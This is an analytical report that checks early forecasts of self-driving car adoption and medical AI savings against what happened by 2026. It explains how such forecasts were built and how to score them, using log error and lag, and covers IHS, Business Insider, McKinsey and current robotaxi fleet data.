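# The track record of early forecasts of AI's benefits in driving and medicine

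## What these forecasts claimed and how they were built

A benefit forecast is a numerical claim about the good a technology will do by some date, such as how many crashes it will prevent or how many lives, hours or dollars it will save. In the mid-2010s, consultancies, market-research firms and academics published many such forecasts about artificial intelligence, often about self-driving cars and medical software. Many of the dates they named have now passed, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened.

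In 2018, the market-research firm IHS Markit forecast in *Autonomous Vehicle Sales to Surpass 33 Million Annually in 2040* that nearly 1 million autonomous vehicles would be sold worldwide in 2025. The world's fleet of driverless taxis reached about 8,000 that year, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). In 2017, the consultancy Accenture estimated in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI could save US health care $150 billion a year by 2026. With 2026 nearly over, the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) calls the effect of AI note-taking and coding tools on health spending uncertain, and Bruce's *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (2026) reports a finding by the Peterson Health Technology Institute that such tools are raising costs. Neither comparison is exact, because the 8,000 counts a fleet rather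 than one year's sales, and note-taking tools belong to only one of the ten uses in Accenture's total.

### Why the mid-2010s produced so many

Driverless cars had gone from failing to looking plausible within a few years. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, challenged teams to send a car with no driver along a 150-mile route, and the best entrant covered just over seven miles. Five cars finished the 2005 challenge, and in 2007 six teams completed a course with traffic rules and moving obstacles. Google's test cars had driven more than 435,000 miles on California's public roads by April 2013, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2013).

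Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that in about 2012, networks of around twelve layers unexpectedly beat many other approaches to computer vision. This mattered for cars because the Eno Center had listed recognising people in the road among the tasks that were harder for computers than for human drivers. It also mattered for medicine, where much diagnosis starts from an image.

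Companies also began to give dates. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, predicted in September 2012 that Americans could experience self-driving cars within five years, and both Nissan and Volvo announced that they would have commercially viable models by 2020. *Autonomous Car Sales Will Hit 21 Million by 2035, IHS Says* (Korosec, 2016) lists investments that followed, including General Motors' purchase of the start-up Cruise for more than $1 billion, its $500 million stake in the ride-hailing company Lyft, and Volkswagen's $300 million investment in Gett, another ride-hailing company. In health care, Accenture reported nearly 70 AI investment deals by mid-2016, compared with fewer than 20 in 2012.

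### Which machines the forecasters had in mind

The usual scale of driving automation comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers and runs up to Level 5. The most important distinction for reading a forecast is who is responsible for the driving. Level 2 systems steer and control speed while a person supervises. They count as driver assistance, as do simpler features such as automatic emergency braking. At Level 3, which remains rare, the manufacturer takes legal responsibility while the system runs, but the driver must be ready to take over. A driverless vehicle (Level 4) drives itself within set areas and conditions, with nobody responsible at the wheel, and a robotaxi is a driverless vehicle that carries paying passengers. Level 5 would remove the limits on place and weather, and no company has reached it.

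Whether Level 2 systems count as self-driving greatly changes the numbers. The IEA estimates that about half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had these systems, up from less than 1 per cent ten years earlier. A forecast of tens of millions of "self-driving cars" for 2025 would therefore look far too high unless it counted Level 2 cars. IHS defined its forecasts fairly carefully. TradeArabia's *Self-driving cars to form 9pc of global auto sales* (2014) reports that the 2014 forecast covered cars that need "no attention" from the driver. The 2018 edition broke sales down into Levels 4 and 5.

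The meaning of "self-driving car" has also changed. When Brooks made his predictions in 2018, people pictured a car a family might own, but now they mostly mean a taxi service. He adds that the American robotaxi companies keep remote staff on call to help when a car can't handle a situation, so he rates the service as somewhat less than true Level 4.

Medical AI has no comparable scale, but most of it falls into a few kinds. Image-reading software examines scans or photographs for signs of disease. Risk-prediction software uses a patient's data to estimate the chance of an event such as deterioration or a return to hospital. Clerical tools write up visits, transcribe speech and suggest billing codes; those that listen to a consultation and draft the note are called AI scribes. In Accenture's $150 billion forecast, help with administrative work contributes $18 billion, more than automated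 image diagnosis ($3 billion) and preliminary diagnosis ($5 billion) combined. The largest item, at $40 billion, is robot-assisted orthopaedic surgery.

### Multiplying the parts

Behind nearly every benefit forecast lies the same product, whether or not the forecaster wrote it out:

benefit = amount of activity × adoption × effect per use × value of each effect

Activity is the total amount of driving or medical care. Adoption is the share of it that uses the technology at a given date. Effect per use is the change each use produces. It depends on a comparison rate, which is the rate without the technology, such as human drivers' crashes per million miles on the same roads. The last part converts crashes or hours into money, and forecasts that count only lives or crashes omit it.

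In a forecast for an invented country, every part turns out to be a modest 20 per cent lower than the forecaster assumed.

| Part | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven in a year | 1,000 billion | 800 billion |
| Share of miles in driverless cars | 20% | 16% |
| Crashes avoided per million driverless miles | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Value of each avoided crash | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Benefit in the year | $8.0 billion | $3.3 billion |

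The forecast is 2.4 times too high, even though no single assumption looks foolish. Errors can also cancel. If two parts had come in 25 per cent above the assumption and two 20 per cent below, the total would have been exactly right, and a reader who checked only the total would have thought the forecaster knew more than he did.

Some of the four estimates can be much further off than others. A driverless car cannot prevent more crashes than human drivers would have had, so the effect per use has a ceiling. Adoption of a new technology starts near zero, so a forecaster can get it wrong by a factor of a hundred. If driverless cars in the invented country covered 0.2 per cent of miles instead of 20 per cent, the benefit would be $80 million, even if the other three estimates were accurate.

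The assumptions in real forecasts can also affect one another. The Eno Center for Transportation estimated that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 per cent of the cars on the road, and 21,700 if they made up 90 per cent. The second estimate is about twenty times the first, although adoption is only nine times as high, largely because Eno assumed that each driverless car would cut crashes by half at the lower share and by nine-tenths at the higher one. Eno also assumed that people would travel more in these cars, by 20 per cent per vehicle at the lower share and 10 per cent at the higher one.

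Medical forecasts can go wrong by leaving out an effect entirely. An AI scribe that saves a doctor time may also help the hospital bill for more. Bruce cites one health system whose revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, money that someone else had to pay. Mehmet Oz, who runs the US Medicare agency, warned that AI will "turbocharge" billing before any savings arrive, according to *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026). It is still unclear how much of any rise comes from doctors seeing more patients and how much from more intensive coding. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to study this with Medicare claims from across the country.

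### Where the numbers came from

Some forecasters asked experts. McKinsey interviewed more than 30 people in Europe, the United States and Asia for *Ten ways autonomous driving could redefine the automotive world* (2015), and Accenture drew on specialists inside and outside the firm.

Another method adds up addressable harm, or harm whose causes the machine could in principle remove. Eno noted that alcohol, distraction, drugs or fatigue play a part in over 40 per cent of fatal crashes in the United States, and that driver error is the main reason for over 90 per cent of all crashes. Because computers do not drink or tire, Eno took these shares as a guide to how many crashes driverless cars might prevent. The weak point of this method is that it subtracts human errors without adding the new errors machines might make. Eno acknowledged this by attaching the condition that malfunctions stay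 minimal and everything else stays constant.

Forecasters predicted adoption by fitting curves, usually the S-shaped curve of a new product, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. Published summaries, however, often give only a starting point and a growth rate. According to Korosec, the 2016 edition of IHS's forecast predicted nearly 600,000 sales in 2025 and growth of 43 per cent a year for the next ten years. Growth at that rate multiplies sales by about 36 over the decade, which gives the 21 million in the headline. Any error in the 2025 figure therefore produces the same percentage error in the 2035 figure.

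Forecasts often started from company announcements. Eno started from Brin's prediction, which pointed to 2017, and the 2020 dates from Nissan and Volvo. It added five years for prices to fall and concluded that driverless cars might reach the mass market by 2022 or 2025. IHS Markit acknowledged that announcements by General Motors, Waymo (Google's self-driving company) and Uber had contributed to its estimate that the first fleets would arrive in 2019.

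Models of fleet turnover estimate how quickly new cars replace old ones. If a car lasts 15 years, as Eno assumed, roughly one-fifteenth of the fleet is scrapped each year, so even if every new car sold from tomorrow were driverless, it would take 15 years to replace all the conventional ones. A forecaster who mistakes driverless cars' share of sales for their share of cars on the road will therefore predict widespread use years too early.

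Some forecasters used surveys of buyers to put a money value on autonomous driving. Montgomery (2018) used them to estimate that the option to buy a fully autonomous car would be worth over $99 billion a year to new-car buyers who were already willing to buy one. He also calculated a total benefit of $3.2 trillion to $6.3 trillion in present value, using scenarios for deployment between 2018 and 2050. However, stated willingness to buy is sensitive to price. In a J.D. Power survey that Eno cites, 37 per cent of people said they would definitely or probably choose autonomous driving in their next car, but the share fell to 20 per cent once they heard that it would add $3,000 to the price.

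### Potential, conditional, expected and target figures

Two forecasts can give the same number but make different claims. A potential benefit is what society would gain if people used the technology everywhere they could and it worked as assumed. For example, crashes cost the US economy $212 billion in 2012, and McKinsey estimated that a fall in accidents of up to 90 per cent "would have potentially saved about $190 billion". McKinsey published this estimate after 2012 had ended, so it measures the size of the problem rather than predicting future savings.

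A conditional forecast estimates the benefit if a stated condition holds. Eno's figures for 10, 50 and 90 per cent adoption are conditional forecasts with no dates. Eno considered this a gap and called for research that would attach dates to aggressive, likely and conservative paths of adoption.

An expected outcome is a claim about what will happen, such as IHS Markit's figure for sales in 2025. An official target states what a government intends. If it pledges to halve road deaths by a certain year, its own analysts may not expect it to succeed. Companies also set targets, as Google did when it aimed to commercialise its cars by 2020. Forecasters who relied on such dates were treating other people's intentions as expected outcomes.

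Some documents fit more than one category. Accenture defined its $150 billion in a footnote as "estimated potential annual benefits", but also said it had assessed the likelihood of adoption for each use. It gave no adoption rates, so readers cannot tell whether the total is based on every hospital using the tools or only some.

Press reports tend to present potential and conditional figures as expected ones. Headlines have little room for conditions, which usually take the longest to explain, and the biggest numbers tend to come with the most demanding conditions. Flacy took the headline figure in *Self-driving cars could save 20,000 American lives a year* from Eno's case of 90 per cent adoption. In the text, Flacy explained the condition and wrote that 10 or 50 per cent adoption was more probable over the next decade.

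McKinsey's estimate changed more as others repeated it. Nextgov's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save 300,000 Lives Per Decade in America* (2015) reached its figure by applying a 90 per cent cut to the 32,719 road deaths of 2013, which gave 29,447 lives saved a year. McKinsey had written of accidents, not deaths, and had attributed the reduction to driver assistance and driverless cars together. The article attributed it to driverless cars, told readers that "this is not merely theoretical", and only later mentioned that everything depended on widespread adoption. It also reported that better road safety "will save" up to $190 billion in health-care costs, where McKinsey had meant the cost of crashes to the whole economy. WardsAuto, describing a McKinsey report, wrote that driverless vehicles "would prevent" almost 300,000 American deaths each decade. Brown's *Self-Driving Cars Will Dent the $871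 Billion Cost of Car Wrecks* repeated the figure, using "will" in the headline and "could" in the text, and took its research from a marketing agency.

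## Turning an old forecast into a claim that can be scored

Because a forecast can change this much as others repeat it, a checker has to start from the document where it first appeared. The checker then writes down the exact claim, decides what kind of claim it is, and chooses the data that will settle it, all before looking up the outcome and comparing it with the claim. Someone who looks up the outcome first can usually find a reading of the forecast that makes it right, or one that makes it wrong.

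### From document to score

The written record should give the quantity, the unit, the place, the date, any condition, and the definition of what the forecaster is counting. Old forecasts often leave some of these out. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a report on past forecasts by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 does not have this ambiguity.

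Anyone checking an old forecast should decide in advance how to interpret its vague words. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, defined "soon" as one to five years, "several" as four to ten, and "significant" growth as more than 15 per cent. It treated "will", "should" and "likely" as predictions that something would happen, and did not count statements with "may", "could" or "perhaps" as forecasts. By these rules, Brown's headline on the cost of car wrecks is a forecast, but the text beneath it is not.

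The kind of claim determines what a miss means. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes conditional projections, which assume that current laws stay in force and that tax credits expire on schedule. The government kept extending the credits for wind and solar power, and EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) cites this as one reason the agency underestimated renewable energy. A miss that follows a change in law is weaker evidence of a flaw in the forecaster's model than an equal miss under unchanged laws. A claim about a potential benefit sets no date, but a checker can still test the effect per use that the claim assumed.

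Finding outcome data is often the slowest part. Mullins looked for two independent sources for each forecast and, when two good sources dated an event a couple of years apart, averaged the dates. About 15 per cent of the settled forecasts rested on a single source. Even a precise forecast can lack a matching statistic. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over, Mullins found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15. Mullins could settle 435 of the 761 forecasts that were specific enough to check. Open Philanthropy notes that the study was pre-registered, meaning the researchers filed their plan publicly before doing the work.

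### The forecasts people remember

People keep quoting forecasts that failed spectacularly long after they have forgotten those that came close. Suppose forecasters publish 100 predictions and 40 fail. If newspapers still quote 20 of the failures but only two of the successes, someone who relies on press cuttings will find a failure rate of 91 per cent instead of the true 40 per cent.

Driving forecasts show the same tendency. In 2021 Gizmodo Australia collected failed predictions by carmakers and technology companies, including the claim by Lyft's president that most of its rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years. The article also mentioned Honda, which said in 2017 that it would have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020 and missed by about three months. Business Insider's *Self-Driving Cars Will Really Take Off In 5 Years* reported an estimate by the consultancy Frost &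 Sullivan that about 180,000 self-driving cars would ship worldwide by 2020, but later articles quoted a different Business Insider figure, 10 million. Open Philanthropy observes that people cite a few prescient examples to defend long-range forecasting and a few bad ones to question it, so selection can also flatter forecasters.

A sample of forecasts is fairer if it is chosen before anyone looks at the outcomes, for example by taking every edition of one forecaster's work. The EIA has released data from most of its projections since 2005. It overestimated energy consumption and coal use, underestimated oil, gas, wind and solar production, and came fairly close on electricity prices.

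Another way is to score every forecast in a chosen set of documents. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) describes a panel that rated all 100 innovations Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in a 1967 book. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. Mullins likewise extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports.

The AI forecasts discussed here fall well short of either standard. Most are known today because they were repeated in the press, which favours large numbers and early dates. IHS comes closest, with several editions of the same forecast, and Rodney Brooks publishes regular scorecards of his own dated predictions. For the others, the share that failed is weak evidence of how well forecasters of the mid-2010s did as a group, but each case can show where a particular calculation went wrong.

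### How to measure the error

For a forecast of an amount, the most useful measure is the log error:

log error = log₁₀(forecast ÷ outcome)

An exact forecast has a log error of 0, one that is ten times too high has a log error of 1, and one that is ten times too low has a log error of −1. For example, Autosphere's *1 in 5 Cars Will Have Level 2 Autonomous Driving Features* reports a Frost & Sullivan forecast of over 11 million "Level 2+" vehicles by 2025. "Level 2+" is a trade term for the more capable Level 2 systems. Computer Weekly's *Road to higher vehicle automation accelerates* reports Berg Insight's estimate that as many as 8 million such cars were sold in 2025. If both firms define "Level 2+" the same way and mean yearly sales, the log error is log₁₀(11 ÷ 8), or about 0.14.

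Percentage error is larger for a forecast that is too high than for one that is too low by the same factor. A forecast ten times too high is off by 900 per cent, but one ten times too low is off by only 90 per cent. *Application Performance Modeling via Tensor Completion* (2022), a paper on predicting how fast software runs, points out that choosing models by their relative error therefore favours models that underestimate. With log error, forecasts that are too high and too low by the same factor have errors of equal size and opposite sign.

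The formula doesn't work when the outcome is zero. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) added one to both the forecast and the outcome when scoring forecasts of how many students would complete a course of study, because the true number was zero in 209 of 608 cases. This works for counts of individual items, but the score depends on the unit. If the forecast was 10 million cars and the outcome was zero, the score is 7.0 when counting in cars and 1.04 when counting in millions of cars.

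Lag measures errors of timing:

lag = date of outcome − date forecast

Honda's "by 2020" deadline passed at the end of December 2020 and its car appeared in March 2021, about a quarter of a year late. Subtracting calendar years would give a lag of one year, so it helps to decide how to measure lag before scoring.

Average lag can make forecasters look better than they were, because lag cannot be calculated until the event has happened. If a forecaster expected an event by 2000 and it has still not happened, the forecast was too early, but the average leaves it out. Mullins found that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, and Fye et al. (2013) had found the same in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. But Mullins could calculate the timing error for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the analysis. A fair summary therefore gives the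 number of events that have not happened alongside the average lag.

Some forecasters state a range, which is correct if the outcome falls inside it. For example, a hypothetical 2018 forecast of 5,000 to 20,000 driverless taxis in 2025 would be correct, because the IEA's figure is about 8,000. A range of 100 to 10 million would also be correct, but it would have been useless to anyone planning for 2025. The checker should therefore also report the width of the range as high ÷ low, which is 4 for the first range and 100,000 for the second. The forecaster's confidence matters too, because about nine in ten of the ranges given with 90 per cent confidence should contain the outcome. Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasters rarely stated their confidence in numbers.

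When a forecast named a single year, Mullins allowed an error of up to 30 per cent of the forecast's length in either direction, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 36 per cent of the forecasts succeeded, compared with 21 per cent expected from random guessing, although Open Philanthropy does not find that model of guessing convincing.

A forecast that is not yet due cannot be scored, but a checker can work out how fast things would now have to move:

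required yearly growth = (forecast ÷ level now)^(1 ÷ years left) − 1

Gardner Business Media's *Study* reports that the 2014 edition of IHS's forecast put yearly sales of self-driving cars at nearly 230,000 in 2025 and 11.8 million in 2035, which implies growth of 48 per cent a year. Roughly 8,000 driverless taxis were operating in 2025. Even on the generous assumption that all of them were sold that year, sales would have to grow by 107 per cent a year to reach 11.8 million in 2035.

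### Ten million self-driving cars by 2020

In 2016 Business Insider forecast that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. It counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or no driver interaction", according to The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road*. The Drive noted that features on cars already sold by Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Infiniti easily met this definition. The venture capitalist Fred Wilson quoted the same definition in *Fun Friday* (2016), a post on the blog AVC, and remarked that his own Tesla met it.

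The chart that Wilson reproduced shows that the forecast counted cars in use rather than yearly sales. According to The Drive, the forecast covered the whole world, although Wilson had to assume this. "By 2020" is taken here to mean by the end of that year. The forecast gives an expected outcome with no stated condition.

The forecast's growth rate supports the broad definition. The Drive reports a rate of 134 per cent a year, which multiplies a fleet by about 70 in five years. The forecast must therefore have started from roughly 140,000 cars, and no company had nearly that many driverless cars. Business Insider also did not expect large numbers of truly driverless cars until well after 2020, so they would make up very little of the 10 million.

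Level 2 cars are the closest match to the definition, because they steer and control speed together. Canalys' *Level 2 autonomous driving Q4 2020 and full year 2020* (2021) put worldwide sales of cars with these features at 11.2 million in 2020, up 78 per cent on 2019. That implies sales of about 6.3 million in 2019, so about 17.5 million were sold in those two years alone. The best-documented driverless fleet is Waymo's in Phoenix, which had more than 300 minivans in October 2020, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*.

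Two other definitions give very different answers. Canalys also estimated that 10 per cent of the world's 1 billion cars had some driver-assistance feature at the end of 2020. Frost & Sullivan counted 115,450 Level 2+ vehicles in 2020, though this may be one year's sales rather than the number on the road.

| What counts as self-driving | Cars in 2020 | Forecast ÷ outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
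| Any driver-assistance feature | about 100 million | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Level 2 | at least 17.5 million | 0.57 or less | −0.24 or lower |
| Level 2+ | 115,450 | 87 | 1.9 |
| Driverless | about 300 | 33,000 | 4.5 |

Business Insider's forecast was too low under the closest match to its own definition. If only "driverless" cars count, it was too high by a factor of more than 30,000, and even if other companies' fleets had brought the total to 3,000, the log error would still be 3.5. The first verdict is fairer, though it is debatable whether Level 2 drivers, who have to watch the road the whole time, have only "limited" interaction. Business Insider's name for the cars was much less accurate than its count, since Canalys itself told carmakers to make clear that "these are not self-driving cars".

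Business Insider separately claimed that full autonomy would debut in 2019, and the score again depends on the definition. Waymo (2020) wrote in October 2020 that for the past year it had given paid driverless rides to invited riders who had signed non-disclosure agreements. If those rides count, the lag is about zero. Waymo opened the driverless service to the public on 8 October 2020, so counting from then gives a lag of one year. But Business Insider, as quoted by Gizmodo Australia, described a car that could handle "the entire range of on-road scenarios" without the driver. No company sells such a car, so the lag is at least seven years so far.

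Most of these details disappeared as the number spread, though Futurism did tell its readers that the forecast covered "user-operated" technology. The World Economic Forum (2017) repeated the 10 million without the definition. Ohio State University's quiz page, *How Many Self Driving Cars will be on the Road by 2020?*, placed all 10 million in the United States and marked that as the correct answer. Hagerty's *Self-driving cars seem further away than ever* (2020) also described the forecast as 10 million cars on America's roads, and said that no fully autonomous cars were on the market.

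### Common errors

Hagerty changed both the place and the definition, which made an underestimate look like a total failure. Defenders of a forecast can use similar changes to make it look more accurate, for example by counting all 100 million cars with driver assistance, even though many of them cannot steer themselves. Some interpretation is unavoidable. When Mullins's team checked a forecast about automobile energy use, it had to include buses and trucks to match the available data. The team rated how much interpretation each forecast needed on a five-point scale, and 41 per cent of the settled forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation.

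Yearly sales and vehicles in use are easy to confuse because both are numbers of cars. The forecast of 10 million was for cars in use, so it shouldn't be compared with the 11.2 million Level 2 cars sold in 2020, although the numbers are close. The difference between sales and fleet size depends on growth. If cars last 15 years and sales are steady, the fleet is 15 times yearly sales, but if sales double every year, it is only about twice yearly sales. Automotive Fleet's *Study Forecasts Nearly 20M Self-Driving Cars by 2025* (2015) reports Juniper Research's forecast of almost 20 million fully autonomous vehicles on the road, which is 87 times the 230,000 sales IHS forecast for the same year. If IHS's sales had doubled every year until then, the fleet would have been about 460,000, and the two forecasts would have differed by a factor of about 43.

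Readers also tend to take "up to" as a central estimate. *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an “Up To” Savings Claim* (Hastak and Murphy, 2012) tested an advertisement promising that new windows would save "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency that commissioned the study, concluded that many consumers are likely to expect the maximum. Nextgov made the same mistake with McKinsey's "up to 90 per cent". Strictly, "up to" sets only an upper limit, so only a fall of more than 90 per cent would prove McKinsey wrong. Like Brooks's predictions that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, this is a one-sided forecast, so scoring it by log error would be misleading.

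A forecast can also seem to come true for unrelated reasons. If crashes fall from 1,000 to 800 while people drive 15 per cent less, crashes have fallen by 20 per cent but crashes per mile by only 6 per cent. The pandemic cut travel in 2020, the target year of many forecasts. Simpler safety technology was spreading as well. In partial data for the 2023 model year, MITRE (2024), a non-profit research organisation, found that five driver-assistance features were each in more than 90 per cent of new American cars, including lane departure warning at 92 per cent. Before crediting driverless cars with a fall in crashes, a checker can compare the fall with those cars' share of the driving. If they cover half a per cent of all miles, on roads of average risk, even a perfect record could account for a fall of only about half a per cent.

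## Scoring the forecasts of self-driving car adoption

Adoption is the part of a benefit forecast with the most room for error. IHS left an unusually useful record for self-driving cars because it forecast worldwide sales for 2025 three times. Its forecast was nearly 230,000 in January 2014, nearly 600,000 in June 2016, and nearly 1 million in January 2018.

### Three forecasts for the same year

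The 2014 forecast covered cars that needed no attention from a driver. According to Gardner Business Media, IHS expected 7 million of the 11.8 million sales in 2035 to be cars that a person could also drive, and 4.8 million to be cheaper models that only drove themselves. IHS assumed that the self-driving equipment would add $7,000 to $10,000 to the price of a car in 2025 and about $3,000 by 2035. It named software reliability and cyber security as the two big technical risks, and warned that a lack of liability laws or government rules could delay sales.

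By 2016 the forecast for 2025 had more than doubled. In an Associated Press interview published in *Insider Q&A* (Durbin 2016), the IHS analyst Jeremy Carlson attributed the increase to heavy investment by carmakers, suppliers and others. The definition had barely changed, since Carlson still described a mix of ordinary cars with an autonomous mode and new designs without driver controls. Korosec adds that IHS also considered regulatory changes and the 2020 Tokyo Olympics, which it expected to spur Japanese industry. Carlson named consumer acceptance and regulation as the main obstacles, but expected regulators to see the benefits and find a solution.

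IHS Markit, as the firm was by then called, counted Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles in its 2018 edition. It said that continuing investment had brought launch dates forward and that carmakers' new ride-hailing brands had raised the expected volume. It also adopted a method that started from demand for travel instead of looking only at unit sales. The forecast for 2025 rose by two-thirds, although the new method could have lowered it because one busy taxi can replace several private cars.

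Most of the published reasons for the two increases concern money, partnerships and announcements, and none is a count of cars already working without a driver. Those developments were good evidence that companies were trying harder, but weak evidence that their cars were close to doing so.

The IEA puts the world's robotaxi fleet at about 8,000 at the end of 2025.

| Edition | Forecast sales in 2025 | Forecast ÷ 8,000 | Log error |
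|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | 230,000 | 29 | 1.46 |
| June 2016 | 600,000 | 75 | 1.88 |
| January 2018 | 1,000,000 | 125 | 2.10 |

This comparison favours IHS because it compares forecast sales for one year with every robotaxi in use. The fleet more than doubled during 2025, so it must have grown by between 4,000 and 8,000 cars. If companies retired few old cars, the 2018 sales forecast was 125 to 250 times too high.

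Each of IHS's two updates to its 2014 forecast was less accurate than the figure it replaced, although forecasts normally improve as the date approaches and more evidence comes in. Even the 2014 figure, the most accurate of the three, was far too high.

The 2018 edition also forecast 51,000 sales in 2021. The world's fleet was still below 4,000 at the end of 2024. Even if it had already been that large three years earlier, the 2021 forecast was at least 13 times too high, a log error of 1.1. Measured against the roughly 300 minivans that Waymo had in Phoenix in late 2020, the log error is 2.2. At least half of the error in the 2025 forecast, and perhaps all of it, was therefore already present in the 2021 figure, so anyone who checked in early 2022 could have seen that the 2025 forecast was probably far too high.

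IHS did better on dates and places than on quantities. It expected the first driverless fleets in 2019, and Waymo was giving paid driverless rides to invited passengers around then. It also expected taxi services to come before private cars, the United States to go first, and China to become the largest market. Commercial robotaxis are now concentrated in the United States and China. But IHS also expected private buyers to get driverless cars in 2021 and Europe to add considerable volume from that year. In its 2026 review, the IEA describes Europe's robotaxis as at the testing stage and mentions driverless cars only in company fleets. Private cars are therefore more than four years behind the forecast, and the delay is still growing.

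Juniper Research forecast the size of the fleet in 2025, so its figure of almost 20 million vehicles can be compared directly with the IEA's. The forecast was about 2,500 times too high, a log error of 3.4.

### Whether a wider definition helps

IHS's own definitions make it hard to justify counting Level 3 cars as well, especially in 2018, when it named Levels 4 and 5. Counting them would also make little difference. For the three forecasts to be right, carmakers would have had to sell about 222,000, 592,000 or 992,000 Level 3 cars in 2025.

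The IEA calls Level 3 systems "very rare". Mercedes-Benz offered its system by subscription in two expensive models. The system worked only on motorways in parts of Germany and the United States, in dense traffic and good weather, at up to 95 kilometres an hour. China granted its first local permits, for two models, in 2025. Even if carmakers had sold 20,000 Level 3 cars that year, the three forecasts would still have been 8, 21 and 36 times too high. Mercedes-Benz dropped Level 3 from its latest models in early 2026, and BMW is reportedly planning to do the same.

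The count could also include driverless vehicles that are not taxis. This matters more, because some companies run many of them. The third-quarter results of the Chinese company WeRide, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), list about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles, of which just over 2,300 are robotaxis. The company also operates driverless buses and street sweepers. If every operator had a similar mix, the world total for 2025 would have been about 14,000 instead of 8,000, and the 2018 forecast would still have been about 70 times too high.

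Cars with Level 2+ systems are not what IHS was forecasting, because their drivers must be ready to take full control instantly. The verdict would change only if these cars were counted, in which case all three forecasts were too low. The IEA estimates that 10 per cent of new cars in China and 6 per cent in the United States had Level 2+ systems in 2025, which amounts to millions of vehicles.

### Driverless fleets in late 2026

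Waymo's fleet grew from 3,500 vehicles in June (Axios, *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*) to about 4,000 in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The service averages more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), or about 18 per car per day. Stumpf counts 15 cities in eight states, while Herger (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) counts 13 metropolitan areas.

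The next-largest operators are Chinese. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to its quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had 2,300 at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East, and its cars in China averaged 21 rides a day. Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Baidu's city count is not comparable with Waymo's 15, because it seems to include places such as London, where Baidu is still testing.

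Tesla's fleet is the hardest to count. Texas's public register of driverless vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos in mid-November, though a registered car may not yet be carrying passengers, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). By the end of the month Tesla had registered 1,107 of its two-seat Cybercabs in Texas, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to Hale (2026) in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Nationally, however, Waymo drives seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's robotaxis, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but the company did not say whether this included supervised driving, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Amazon's robotaxi company,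 Zoox, is smaller still by most measures, and in June Axios reported that the three Chinese companies were well ahead of both Tesla and Zoox.

Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide together had about 9,100 robotaxis in the autumn of 2026, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. Including Baidu, Tesla and Zoox would raise the total, but probably not enough to bring it close to a forecast of 1 million.

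Most of the benefits forecasters promised depend on miles driven, not the number of cars. The best public data come from California, where companies must report to the state's utilities regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 33.3 million miles and 4.08 million rides for the third quarter of 2026. Half a million rides a week nationwide is about 6.5 million a quarter. If Waymo's cars elsewhere drive as far per ride as they do in California, Waymo drove about 53 million miles nationwide. Adding one-seventh for Tesla gives roughly 61 million.

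Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, according to the Federal Highway Administration, or 825 billion a quarter. So the driverless share is:

61 million ÷ 825 billion ≈ 0.007 per cent

That is about one mile in 14,000. The true figure could be higher, because Waymo may give well over half a million rides a week and the estimate leaves out smaller operators, but even doubling it would give only 0.015 per cent. Some local shares differ greatly from the national average. In San Francisco, Waymo overtook Lyft in 2025 as the second most-used ride-hailing service.

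In California, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no rider on board, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. Total miles rose by 18 per cent while rides fell by 3 per cent. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including a fleet that grew faster than demand, cars preparing for new areas, and the after-effects of a pause in motorway driving, but the data are not enough to tell which mattered most. Miles without a rider should not count towards a forecast of what share of people's travel will be driverless.

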